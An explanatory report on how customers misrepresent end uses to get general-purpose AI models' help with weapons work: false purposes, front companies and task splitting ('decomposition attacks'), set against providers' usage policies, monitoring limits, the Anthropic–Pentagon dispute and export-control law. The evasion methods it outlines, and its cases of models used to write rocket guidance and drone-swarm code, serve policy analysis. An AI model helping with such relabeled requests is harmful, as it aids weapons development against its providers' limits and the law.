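# Preventing end-use relabeling when general-purpose AI is restricted from weapons applications

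## What is end-use relabeling, and why are general-purpose models open to it?

End-use relabeling means obtaining a restricted product or service by misrepresenting what it is for or who will use it. Exporters of machine tools, electronics and chips have faced it since at least the 1980s. Companies that train AI models now face it too, because they sell their models widely but forbid certain weapons uses. A customer who wants a model for a forbidden use can claim a different purpose, buy access through another company, or split the work into requests so small that none looks like weapons work.

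Most of the vocabulary comes from arms control and export control. An item's end use is what somebody finally does with it, and the end user is whoever does it. *Dual–use and arms trade control*, from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), defines dual-use items as goods, software and technologies with both civilian and military applications. The controls exist to prevent diversion. *End-User Certification* (2008), from the research group Small Arms Survey, counts it as diversion when exported weapons reach an unauthorised user, or when the authorised user breaks commitments made before the export. The second case matters a good deal for AI, because a customer with a valid account can divert a service without moving anything, by putting it to a use they promised to avoid.

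Governments have long asked arms buyers to sign end-use certificates. UNODA, the United Nations disarmament office, says these certificates are effective only within a wider system in which officials assess the risk of diversion before licensing a sale, verify the paperwork, and keep some control after shipment. *The Arms Trade Treaty* (2025), from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, has a chapter on how people misuse the documents.

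A general-purpose model is an AI model built for many tasks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) contrasts general-purpose AI with systems specialised for one function, such as playing chess. A single general-purpose model can write code, interpret photographs and explain engineering, so its weapons uses rely on the same abilities as its civilian uses. The provider is the company that trains such a model or sells access to it.

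### Three ways round a restriction

A hypothetical firm says it builds drones for surveying crops, but it is building armed drones for a buyer it does not want to name. It wants a capable model to help with the software and engineering, but the model's provider forbids weapons development.

The simplest method is to state a false purpose. The firm opens an account in its own name and describes all its work as agriculture. It asks how to recognise objects in aerial photographs, plan routes, and get more flying time from a battery. A real crop-survey company needs to know all of this, and the firm may well survey a few fields to make its story believable.

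If the provider has closed the firm's account, or a government has blacklisted the firm, the firm needs a false customer. For example, a small agricultural consultancy with a clean record could sign up and pass the model's answers to the firm. Export controllers call such a buyer a front company. An innocent reseller can serve the same purpose if it sells access without asking many questions.

Task splitting lets the firm avoid asking for an armed drone outright, which would reveal its purpose. The firm divides the job into questions that a hobbyist or a farm engineer might ask, spreads them over weeks, accounts or rival providers, and puts the answers together in its own workshop. If it cannot make part of the job look innocent, it does that part without the model. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) calls this general pattern a "decomposition attack", in which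 a query that a safety system would refuse becomes a series of mundane ones that it answers. How well a provider can detect the pattern is a separate research question.

Each trick hides a different fact. To catch a false purpose, the provider has to learn something about the firm's workshop. To catch a false customer, it has to learn who owns the consultancy and who receives its work. To catch task splitting, it has to look at the requests together. In practice the firm would combine all three, with the consultancy splitting the task into separate questions and claiming they concern a wheat crop that doesn't exist.

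The firm might also tell the truth at sign-up, survey crops for two years, then accept a military contract and keep using the same account. This is diversion under the Small Arms Survey's definition, but any check at sign-up would have correctly approved the firm.

### Why a model is harder to control than a missile part

Unlike a part made for a missile, a model's answer can have many civilian users, needs no physical shipment across a border, and doesn't end up in a building that an inspector could in principle visit.

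First, the same answer serves both uses. *AI safety is not a model property*, an essay from AI Snake Oil, a newsletter critical of claims made for AI, illustrates this with phishing, the use of fraudulent emails to steal passwords. A phishing email is an ordinary email, and the harmful part is the web page it links to, which the model is never given. A model could therefore reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails. Wybitul gives the example of a question about which features of a virus's surface human antibodies recognise. Whether the question is harmless depends on who asks it and why, and the safety system can infer that only from the customer's own text, which the customer can make up. In the drone case, the firm could simply write "this is for wheat".

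A more capable model might do somewhat better, because it could detect when a customer who claims to be surveying crops asks questions that don't fit that use. That would catch careless liars, but it would not supply facts the customer has left out.

Export law has the same problem. Kolja Brockmann, writing for SIPRI, explains that control lists generally cover software if it was "specially designed or modified" for a controlled item, and technical information if the item's controlled performance requires it. A general-purpose model does not easily meet either test. Brockmann adds that controlling every transfer of such widely applicable models would seriously disrupt AI development and trade. Specialised military AI is easier to control, because many arms producers collect and label their own training data, or commission it, and that data is evidence of what the finished model is for. The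 drone firm need not train a model that leaves such evidence if a general-purpose one already does the job.

Software can also be copied, unlike a machine tool. If a machine tool is moved to an arms factory, a visitor to the tractor factory can notice that it is missing. But the drone firm can run the same image-recognition code on its survey drones and its armed ones, and show visitors only the survey drones.

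The use also happens out of sight. Brockmann points out that transfers of models and data are nearly always intangible, so they are much less visible to the authorities than goods at a customs post. Enforcement then depends on investigation, including audits that use digital forensics. Brockmann also notes that some companies and researchers may not realise they are exporters.

### Where a restriction can sit

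A rule against weapons uses can take effect in several places. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) decided a dispute between Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, and the US Department of War, as the Department of Defense now calls itself. It lists three layers of protection on the commercial version of Claude: training that shapes how the model responds, safeguards that detect and sometimes interrupt harmful activity in real time, and a usage policy that customers agree to. Public law is a fourth place to restrict weapons uses.

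The model's own refusals come first and are based on the least information. According to the court order, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial Claude in 2025 when the model refused some of its prompts. Anthropic then worked with the government and outside partners to make the model usable for the agency's mission. The CDC is about as legitimate a customer as exists for questions about disease, yet resolving the problem still took people who knew who was asking.

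AI Snake Oil describes monitoring by the provider as a far easier technical problem than building safety into the model, because an analyst can judge an account on hundreds of requests together and sometimes has an actual attack as evidence of intent. But much of this judgment comes after the customer already has the answers.

A contract or licence binds the customer even where the provider cannot see how the model is used. The usual sanction is loss of service, which will worry an honest company more than a new front company. The law adds penalties and investigators with powers that no provider has. Its catch-all rules also cover items that are not on the control lists but are headed for certain forbidden end uses.

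### What the provider can see on each route

A model keeps its refusals wherever it is used, unless someone removes them. The provider can monitor only the information it receives, which depends on how the customer accesses the model.

| Route of access | What the provider can see | What stays hidden from it |
|---|---|---|
| Direct account | Account details; requests and answers, usually for about 30 days | What the customer does with the answers; stored content, if the customer has a no-retention agreement |
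| Reseller or cloud platform | Often no stored requests or answers, because the platform keeps them | Often the final customer as well |
| Closed government network | Anything from almost nothing to filters that the provider runs itself, depending on the contract | The operation that the answers serve |
| Downloaded weights | Download counts at best | Who runs the model, for what, and with what changes |

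Providers can see how a model is used most clearly when the customer has a direct account, but even then their records are limited. OpenAI, which makes the GPT models, by default keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, and these may include prompts and responses. Approved customers can have their content excluded from the logs, and are then responsible for their own users' compliance. OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw this exclusion for particular models and customers when it needs to investigate severe risks. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* sets a similar 30-day period for the company's most capable models from June 2026. The stated reason is that some misuse shows only across many requests. Anthropic's *Covered Models* describes a temporary exception for eligible business customers, whose traffic still passes through real-time classifiers, the automatic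 filters that score requests for harm. Weapons projects last much longer than 30 days, so if the drone firm spreads its questions over a year and no filter flags them, the early ones will be deleted before the later ones arrive.

When a customer uses a model through a cloud platform, the records are usually held by the platform's operator instead of the model's provider. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells access to many companies' models through a service named Bedrock. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS keeps all traffic to Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 for up to 30 days and may have its own staff review what classifiers flag. For most OpenAI models, it keeps only the flagged traffic. AWS shares none of this traffic with the model's provider. It retains no content from some older models, and its *Data retention* lists Claude Opus 4.8 as one of these, whatever setting the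 customer picks. A separate product called Claude Platform on AWS leaves the retained data with Anthropic, as a direct account does. A firm that sent half its questions directly to Anthropic and half through Bedrock would leave each company with only part of the record.

Providers' oversight varies most on closed government networks. Claude Gov, the version of Claude for national security users, records risk scores for prompts, but the US District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic cannot read the scores and that the safeguard cannot intervene. The usage policy there is "a purely contractual limit". OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes nearly the opposite arrangement, in which the models run only in the cloud, behind classifiers that OpenAI operates and updates, with security-cleared staff involved. OpenAI says this lets it verify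 independently that the department respects its limits. That is the company's own account, published the day after it reached the deal, whereas the court was reciting undisputed facts. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reports that Google agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request. Since a defence ministry has little reason to hide that it is military, the risk on this route is use beyond the agreed terms. A provider without access would probably learn about such use from the press, if at all.

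Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who downloads them can run the model on their own machines. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that nobody can centrally monitor such a model, and that a user can trivially switch off any filter outside it. The provider also cannot take the model back. OpenAI returned GPT-4o users to the previous version after outside testers found problems with an April 2025 update, but it cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over three million downloads a month. The drone firm does not need its story about crops to get an open-weight model, because nobody asks what the model is for. A licence or the law may still forbid the use.

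### Weapons that are nearly always forbidden, and weapons that are not

The usefulness of a false label depends on the weapon. Work on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons is almost always forbidden, whoever the customer is. Brockmann finds that existing treaties and export regimes cover AI transfers destined for such weapons and give clear guidance on when to deny a licence. A provider can therefore treat the subject matter as suspect and ask for credentials before answering, with only modest disruption to other users. Wybitul estimates that even a crude system that demanded verification for every pathogen-related question would affect only 0.85% of queries. It would inconvenience vaccine researchers, among others, but a weapons maker posing as one would still have to produce the credentials.

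With conventional arms, the same engineering questions can serve lawful or unlawful work. A manufacturer licensed to build drones for its own country's army may be acting lawfully, but sending the same design to a country under a United Nations arms embargo would probably be unlawful. Brockmann reports that, after many years of discussion, states have not codified which military applications of AI call for especially strict export controls. Topics such as image recognition and route planning are also far too common to put behind a credential check, since many software developers ask about them.

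This gives the drone firm one more option, which a maker of nerve agents lacks. If a provider accepts licensed defence work, the firm can drop its cover story about crops, admit that it builds armed drones, and lie only about the buyer.

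## Which weapons uses do AI providers forbid, and for whom?

Whether the drone firm can admit to building armed drones depends on whose model it wants to use. Anthropic and OpenAI forbid weapons development in their general terms but make exceptions for some customers. Google's general policy on generative AI has no rule on weapons.

### What the general terms cover

Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, whose current version took effect on 12 November 2026, has the longest weapons clause. Customers may not use Claude to develop, produce, modify, design or test weapons or "weapons functionalities", which presumably means the features that make a larger system a weapon. They also may not use it to develop software or components for operating weapons, including targeting and fire control, or to put weapons on a drone. The rule on buying and selling covers only deals that are illegal or evade licensing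 or export controls, so a licensed dealer could apparently use Claude for a lawful sale. For nuclear, chemical, biological and radiological weapons, and for explosive devices, Anthropic forbids every step from design to deployment planning, with no exception for lawful work.

These rules apply to anyone who sends Claude a prompt, including people who reach it through a cloud platform, a reseller or another company's product. Anthropic does not exclude entire industries, so a missile manufacturer may use Claude for payroll. Some military work falls under other headings, such as battlefield management, which appears in the clause on surveillance.

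OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), effective from 20 November 2026, forbid customers to develop, procure or use weapons, whether conventional, chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI does not limit its ban on procurement to illegal purchases. The policies also require OpenAI's review and approval for any national security, law enforcement or intelligence purpose. An army would therefore need approval even for work that involves no weapon, such as summarising intelligence reports.

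Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, last changed on 17 December 2024, forbids content that facilitates terrorism, violence or illegal activity. A company building armed drones under licence could argue that it does none of these things, though Google might answer that a weapon facilitates violence. The policy applies only to Google products that refer to it, so a defence contract can have different terms.

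Meta has attached its weapons rules mainly to the licences of its downloadable Llama models. The rules for Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, forbid military use, warfare and weapon development, but in November 2024 Meta announced that US defence agencies and their contractors could use Llama.

| Provider | Acts covered | Weapons covered | Who can get an exception | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
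| Anthropic | Design, development, production and testing; operating weapons software; illegal purchase or sale | All, with stricter rules for nuclear, chemical, biological and radiological weapons and explosive devices | Certain government customers, by contract | Warning, slower or limited service, suspension or termination |
| OpenAI | Development, procurement and use | All | Specific partners, case by case | Loss of access or unspecified "other penalties", with a right of appeal |
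| Google | No weapons acts named | None named | Anyone with an educational, documentary, scientific or artistic purpose, or whose use brings public benefits that outweigh the harm | None stated in the policy |

Anthropic can impose its penalties merely on suspicion of a breach. Google uses both automated systems and human reviewers to find breaches, according to its help page about enforcement, *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*.

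### Who can get an exception

Anthropic reserves its exceptions for governments. It may sign contracts with "certain governmental customers" that fit the restrictions to the customer's mission and legal powers, if it judges that the remaining restrictions and safeguards are adequate. A private manufacturer is not a governmental customer, even if an army is its only client. People working in cybersecurity and the life sciences can apply for looser automatic filters through Anthropic's programmes, but its policy lists no such programme for weapons engineers.

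OpenAI can grant an exception to any "specific partner", which could include a private drone maker. OpenAI may require written terms, and the exception applies only to the approved partner and use, under the approved conditions. In its principles for national security partnerships, OpenAI gives priority to the United States and its allies, but also considers a partner's democratic governance, respect for human rights and legal oversight.

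These principles allow much military work, including offensive operations and some targeting. OpenAI refuses mass domestic surveillance, uses that evade the law or legal oversight, and the use of force without "appropriate human judgment". Such judgment requires people to decide the conditions in which a system may operate, such as the type of target, the area and the length of time, but does not require a person to approve every strike.

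A drone maker with a lawful customer can therefore apply to OpenAI in its own name, and OpenAI learns whom it is serving and why. With Anthropic, the same company must either give up using the model for weapons work or lie about it. Exceptions give lawful manufacturers a reason to be honest, though a dishonest manufacturer can still lie about the buyer.

### How the rules have changed

Until November 2022, OpenAI required developers to register their applications, similar to how an exporter states the end use when applying for a licence. It then replaced registration with monitoring for violations.

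Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI banned both "weapons development" and "military and warfare". It then deleted the military ban, as *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (Biddle, 2024) reported, but it still bans weapons development. In IBTimes UK's *Why Is Tech Giant OpenAI Weakening Firm's Stance Against Business With Militaries?*, Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, calls it disingenuous to contribute to warfighting platforms while claiming no involvement in weapons. OpenAI set out its current approval requirements for national security work on 21 October 2026.

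Anthropic's weapons clause has become more detailed. In June 2024 Anthropic barred customers from producing, modifying, designing, marketing or distributing weapons. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) announced a further revision, which took effect on 15 September 2025. The current clause no longer lists marketing and distribution, but does list illegal acquisition. The previous wording appears in ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy*, on a site that tracks such documents.

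The rules on components, weapons software and drones came with Anthropic's latest revision, announced on 8 October 2026. *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes most of the changes as clarifications and says they draw on misuse the company had seen over the past year, including in weapons development.

In its 2018 AI Principles, Google promised not to design weapons. It removed that promise in February 2025, and its general policy on generative AI did not replace it. When Google last updated that policy, it said in *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* that it was adding no new rules.

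### Does the wording reach the drone firm?

If the drone firm asks Claude to design the latch that releases a bomb, Anthropic's clause plainly applies, because the latch is a component for operating a weapon. The clause also applies to image recognition that picks out vehicles to attack. It is harder to say whether it covers the battery. If the firm is designing the whole armed drone, it is using Claude to develop a weapon, and the battery is part of that work. But a supplier that makes only batteries, and sells the same ones to farmers, is not obviously working on a "weapons functionality".

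OpenAI's phrase "weapons development" could cover all of these parts or only the finished drone. Such short wording lets OpenAI decide each case on its facts, but it gives an honest supplier little idea of what is forbidden.

A subcontractor may not know that it is designing part of a weapon. For example, the drone firm could order the latch from a small workshop and say that it will drop seed capsules over fields, and the workshop could then design it with Claude. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI specifies in its weapons rule whether a customer must know about the weapon to break it. Anthropic could close the workshop's account, but this would punish the company that was deceived, and the drone firm could order its next latch elsewhere.

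Both providers have rules that partly cover the consultancy acting as a front. Anthropic forbids customers from giving a banned company access to Claude, coordinating several accounts to avoid detection, or reselling access without permission. OpenAI requires approval for services that give third parties direct access to its models. A consultancy that types in the questions and emails the answers does not clearly provide "access". It still breaks the weapons rule if it is helping to build a weapon, but the provider has to discover this before it can enforce the rule.

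If the firm honestly surveys crops at first and only later accepts a military contract, its original work complied with the policy. Once it asks Claude to help fit weapons to its drones, it breaches the clause, which specifically covers weaponising drones and retrofitting hardware. If it does the conversion without Claude, using object-recognition code that Claude wrote for the surveys, it arguably breaches nothing, because Anthropic's clause covers using its products to develop weapons and the firm is no longer using Claude.

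OpenAI forbids customers to train competing models on its models' outputs, and this ban still applies if somebody does so later, for another party, or through an intermediary. Its rule on weapons does not include similar terms. OpenAI could add them, but it would still need some way to find out about later use.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon publicly disputed how far a provider should relax its terms for a government. Anthropic says it was the first leading AI company to put models on the US government's classified networks and had supported the military since June 2024. In autumn 2025, the Pentagon wanted to add Claude to GenAI.mil, an internal platform. *Court rules Pentagon can't ban Anthropic's AI models* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses".

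Anthropic agreed to drop most of its usage restrictions for the military, according to *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). It refused to drop two, which ruled out fully autonomous weapons and the mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth*, issued on 27 February 2026, gives a reason for each. Anthropic did not consider current models reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and it regarded mass domestic surveillance as a violation of fundamental rights. It added that, to its knowledge, the two restrictions had not affected any government mission.

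Hegseth had announced earlier that day that the department would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Anthropic pointed out that the government had previously reserved this label for US adversaries and had never publicly applied it to an American company. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and Hegseth declared that military contractors could not do any business with the company. Anthropic later said the designation had cost it billions of dollars in lost business.

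OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a Pentagon contract on the same day. According to Built In's *Is OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?*, the contract permits "all lawful purposes" but has three red lines, including one on autonomous weapons. That red line applies where law or policy requires human control, so the government could change the limit by changing the policy. OpenAI still said its agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's. The Intercept (2026) objected that the public had no proof the limits would hold.

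Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts. On 27 August 2026, Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in San Francisco struck down the designation made under 10 U.S.C. 3252. That law concerns risks such as sabotage or malicious changes to national security systems, and Lin held that it did not apply to a supplier that openly insisted on contract terms. Government officials had conceded that Anthropic had no "backdoor" into its deployed models.

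Lin also found that the government had violated the Constitution by retaliating against Anthropic for protected speech and by failing to give the company adequate notice or a chance to respond. She blocked Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors as well, but left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude.

On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The case was a separate complaint from Anthropic, so the decision did not overturn Lin's ruling. The majority rejected the claim of retaliation and found the designation reasonable, given that Anthropic had refused to allow the two uses. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down unexpectedly and cause military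 operations to fail.

The courts disagreed about the government's motive, but their technical points are compatible. Lin considered whether Anthropic could interfere with a deployed model, and the evidence indicated that it could not. Katsas's worry does not depend on interference, because a model trained to refuse certain requests might refuse one in the middle of an operation.

After the September ruling, the Pentagon could keep Anthropic out of military contracts, but Lin's order still protected the company's other business with military contractors. Anthropic said it was considering asking the full appeals court to review that ruling, and the government could appeal Lin's order.

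### Who should set the limits?

One argument for Anthropic's position is that a supplier may decide what it sells and on what terms, and a customer who dislikes the terms can go elsewhere. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepted that the department could choose its contractor and offered to help it switch to another. A second argument is that a manufacturer tends to know how its product fails. When it gives up a valuable contract rather than let a model control weapons without human oversight, that is some evidence that its warning is sincere.

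The argument for the government's side is that nobody elected Anthropic. Congress, the courts and the military's own rules determine what soldiers may do, and a company's lawyers should not have a veto as well, especially over an operation already under way. OpenAI makes a large part of this argument in its principles, though it sets limits of its own. It wants decisions about how governments use AI to be made by accountable democratic institutions, not "a small group of private actors". The argument is stronger when fewer companies can supply a leading model, because a government that rejects one company's terms then has few alternatives.

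Permission for "all lawful uses" can expand without any change to the contract, because the Pentagon writes some of the policies that govern its own use of AI. A fixed list of forbidden uses avoids this problem but leaves a private company to interpret the list.

The two positions conflict less than the litigation suggests, because Anthropic and the Pentagon may each refuse the other's terms, as both Amodei and Lin accepted. The harder question is how far the government may go in penalising a company for refusing, and the two courts answered it differently under different laws.

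### Customers who do not negotiate

The Pentagon argued over the terms because it was buying openly and wanted permission for what it might do. A customer hiding a weapons project has no reason to object to a clause it plans to break, since it can accept the terms and lie about what it is doing.

Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) covers misuse the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including conventional weapons development. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* counts six weapons cases, three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. The group in Yemen used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, instead of software engineers to write guidance and control code, and test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success.

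Such customers can also gain more from AI models than before. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, says in Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) that models a year earlier would have been worse at optimising a drone or a missile's software.

In one of the Russian cases, freelancers worked on a swarm of attack drones. Tom's Hardware's *Russian freelancers use Claude to program autonomous combat drone swarm* describes target selection and detonation without a human in the loop. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for fully autonomous weapons, but the freelancers used it for one without negotiating an exception.

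## How do catch-all export controls reach items that are on no list?

A provider can only close an account, but since about 1990 some governments have used catch-all controls to apply the penalties of export law to sales of items that are on no control list. These controls require a licence when the exporter knows of a forbidden end use or end user, or when the government tells the exporter of one.

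### Why a list misses a false label

A control list describes items by their technical properties. If it covers machine tools above a certain accuracy, an exporter can compare a tool with the list without knowing anything about the buyer. This makes the list easy to apply, but it also lets a weapons maker order a tool just below the threshold with little need to lie about its purpose, because nobody asks. A government could lower the threshold, but it would then have to license many ordinary sales, such as those to tractor factories.

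By 1990 it was clear that companies in several Western countries had supplied weapons programmes in Iraq and Libya, partly with unlisted goods. That December, President George H. W. Bush announced the Enhanced Proliferation Control Initiative, which tied licences to what the buyer would do with an item. Germany and Britain added similar clauses to their laws around the same time, and the European Union included one in its first common regulation on dual-use exports in 1994. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the American clauses were meant for widely available items that were still useful for making missiles or nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. A general-purpose AI model fits that description well.

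### Which end uses American law forbids

The American catch-all clauses are in Part 744 of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers. *EAR Part 744*, a set of BIS slides by Tongele, Johnson and colleagues, sets out the main end uses and where each rule applies.

| End use | Items covered | Where the rule applies |
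|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosives, and some other nuclear work such as isotope separation | All items under US jurisdiction | Everywhere except 22 countries, most of them European |
| Missiles and drones | All items under US jurisdiction | Everywhere, if the system is for delivering weapons of mass destruction; otherwise in listed countries such as China, Russia, Israel and the United Arab Emirates, if the range is at least 300 km or the capability is unknown |
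| Chemical and biological weapons | All items under US jurisdiction | Everywhere |
| Military use | All items for Russia and Belarus; specified items, such as machine tools, cameras and navigation equipment, for China and four other countries | Those seven countries |
| Military intelligence | All items under US jurisdiction | Ten countries, including China, Russia and Iran |

US jurisdiction covers goods leaving the United States, American-made items already abroad, and some foreign products that contain enough controlled American parts or are made with American production equipment.

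The end-use rules leave out much conventional weapons work. If a factory in Brazil builds short-range armed drones for the Brazilian army, for example, none of these rules would require an American company to get a licence before selling it unlisted goods, even if the company knew what the factory made. The State Department's separate arms regulations might still apply, because they bar Americans from helping foreigners develop or produce listed weapons without authorisation. CSET gives the example of an American who uses an AI system to help a foreigner build a better weapon. It is less clear whether merely selling access to a model counts as such help.

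### What the seller has to know

The clauses apply when the exporter has "knowledge" of the forbidden use. The regulations define knowledge broadly, to include awareness of a high probability as well as certainty or near certainty. Officials can infer that awareness from evidence that an exporter consciously disregarded facts it had or wilfully avoided learning more. According to CSET, exporters who deliberately avoid finding out how an item will be used are treated as having known if the use turns out to be forbidden.

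BIS's "Know Your Customer" guidance lists red flags, such as a customer who won't discuss the end use, who turns down routine installation and training, or whose order doesn't suit its business, like a small bakery ordering sophisticated computers. An exporter who notices a red flag has to ask about it before going ahead. If the answers resolve the doubt, the sale can proceed; otherwise, the exporter should drop it or apply for a licence. When there are no red flags, the exporter generally has no duty to check what the customer says.

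BIS can also require a licence by notifying a company that a sale could involve a forbidden end use or end user, whatever the company knew or believed before. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the Commerce Department has fairly regularly sent these "is informed" letters to American exporters of semiconductors and chip-making equipment. The letters are usually private and concern specific Chinese customers. This matters for relabeling because an intelligence agency may know who is behind a front company when the exporter has no means of finding out.

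BIS notifies everyone about a company by putting it on the public Entity List. It does this when it has reasonable cause, based on specific facts, to believe that the company is or may become involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy. The obvious way around a listing is to buy through an unlisted subsidiary. In September 2025 BIS extended the restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed entities, but it suspended the rule that November. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension until 10 January 2027.

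Finally, the regulations restrict what "US persons" may do, even when no American item is involved. The term covers citizens and permanent residents wherever they are, anyone inside the United States, and American companies, including their foreign branches. They may not support nuclear, chemical or biological weapons work almost anywhere, missile work in the listed countries, or military intelligence in ten countries. Support includes brokering, consulting and any other service that assists the forbidden use. In July 2024 BIS proposed extending the restrictions to support for foreign militaries and security services more generally. It received about 70 public comments, many asking for a narrower rule, and Tongele and colleagues say it is still reviewing them.

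### The crop-survey firm, with and without warning signs

Suppose the drone firm from the earlier example works in a country on none of these lists, and its hidden buyer is the Russian army. The firm's armed drones can fly 400 km, so helping to develop them for Russia is a forbidden end use. Suppose also that the answers the firm gets from an American model count as exported technology, which is disputed.

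In the first version, there is no warning sign. The firm has a website and some real farming customers, pays its bills from a local bank, and asks how to recognise objects in photographs and how to get more flying time from a battery. The provider isn't aware of any high probability of weapons work and hasn't ignored any evidence of it. It needs no licence and has done nothing wrong, although the firm is using its model to help build armed drones for Russia. The catch-all clause has no effect until somebody learns what the firm is doing.

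In the second version, the provider has two warning signs. The firm asks how to release a 20 kg load in flight, although its drone is meant to take photographs, and a foreign trading company with no visible connection to farming pays its invoices. Neither fact is proof, because some farm drones spray fertiliser and small companies can have odd financial arrangements, but the provider now has to ask about both. If the firm names its fertiliser customers and explains who the trading company is, the provider can reasonably continue. If the firm refuses to answer and the provider keeps serving it, officials could treat this as conscious disregard of the facts, and so as knowledge.

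The two signs would probably reach different parts of the provider, with the billing department seeing the payment and an automated filter or a safety team seeing the question about the load. BIS's guidance warns that a company can be held to what its employees know, so it is risky for a provider to keep the two signs separate. It is less clear whether a company "knows" something that a filter recorded but no employee read, because the definition refers to facts known to a person and its drafters had sales staff in mind.

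An "is informed" letter would settle the matter in either version. If American intelligence had traced the drones to the firm, BIS could tell the provider to stop, regardless of the firm's story about wheat.

### The European version

Article 4 of the EU's current dual-use export regulation, Regulation 2021/821, covers a similar set of uses. It applies to unlisted items intended for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or missiles that can deliver them, for a military end use in a country under an arms embargo, or for use as parts in illegally exported military goods.

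The exporter's obligations depend on how much it knows. If a national authority tells the exporter that the items are or may be intended for one of these uses, the exporter needs a licence. If the exporter is itself aware of such a use, it must notify the authority, which then decides whether to require a licence. If the exporter only has grounds to suspect such a use, the regulation does not require a licence, but each member state may require one under national law.

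This would change the second version of the drone case. A request about dropping a load and an odd payment are plainly grounds for suspicion, but a European provider could argue that they did not make it aware of anything. The law of the member state it exported from would then determine whether it could continue. An American provider has a weaker version of that defence, because awareness of a high probability counts as knowledge and the red-flag guidance calls for resolving the doubt before the sale. But a European exporter that does become aware must report the case to the government, whereas an American one can drop the sale without telling the government, and the firm can try the next supplier.

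### Does the law reward sellers for not asking?

Catch-all clauses move much of the work from the government to the seller. The government no longer has to predict which items a weapons maker will want, but the seller has to judge what each customer intends to do with an item. This is sensible to the extent that the seller, unlike the government, talks to the customer.

It also gives the seller a reason to ask few questions. A provider that asks the drone firm for a list of its farms may get an evasive answer. That is a red flag, and handling it takes staff time and may lose the provider the sale. The exchange also creates a record that a prosecutor could use. A competitor that asks nothing is generally allowed to take the customer's word, and it creates no such record even if it is serving the same weapons project.

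The rule on wilful blindness covers exporters who avoid learning about the end use. BIS tells exporters in its guidance not to "self-blind". For instance, a company may not instruct its sales staff to stop customers from talking about the end use, and a policy of avoiding bad news usually makes the penalty heavier. The rule works well against a seller who suspects something and avoids finding out more, but much less well against one who never built a system that would have raised the suspicion, because not collecting information differs from avoiding it, and a company can usually give another reason for not collecting it.

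AI providers can have good reasons not to know what their customers do. No-retention agreements, for example, protect customers' trade secrets and personal data. A provider that signs one will know less about its customers' weapons work, and it would be hard to prove that it signed to avoid knowing. Yet a provider that keeps and reads its records has far better evidence of how its product is used than any seller of machine tools. The knowledge standard could therefore restrict the providers with the best monitoring most, which would discourage monitoring.

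Some export rules avoid the problem by applying even when the seller cannot establish the relevant facts. The rule on missiles and drones covers systems of "indeterminate capability" in the listed countries, so an exporter who knows that a customer there builds drones, but cannot find out how far they fly, needs a licence. If the crop-survey firm were in the United Arab Emirates, its cover story would raise the question of range, because the firm has already said that it makes drones. American chip rules work in a similar way. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), factories must presume that certain advanced chips are restricted when the designer is not approved or authorised, unless they can overcome the presumption in one of a few permitted ways.

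A presumption also burdens honest customers, who have to prove their innocence. That burden is tolerable for drones in about twenty countries or for a small number of chip designers, but not for everyone who asks a model about image recognition.

### Is a model something that can be exported?

All of this assumes there is an item to control. Export law recognises goods, software and technology, where technology means information needed to develop, produce or use something. In the SIPRI analysis, Brockmann concludes that a model could count as either software or technology. The international definition of technical data includes the word "models", next to blueprints, diagrams and formulae, but this gives the conclusion less support than it seems to. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the same word has been in the American definition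 since at least 1996, when it cannot have referred to AI models of today's kind.

General-purpose models mostly do not meet the criteria for listed software and technology, but catch-all clauses also cover unlisted software and technology if the exporter knows of a forbidden use or has been told of it.

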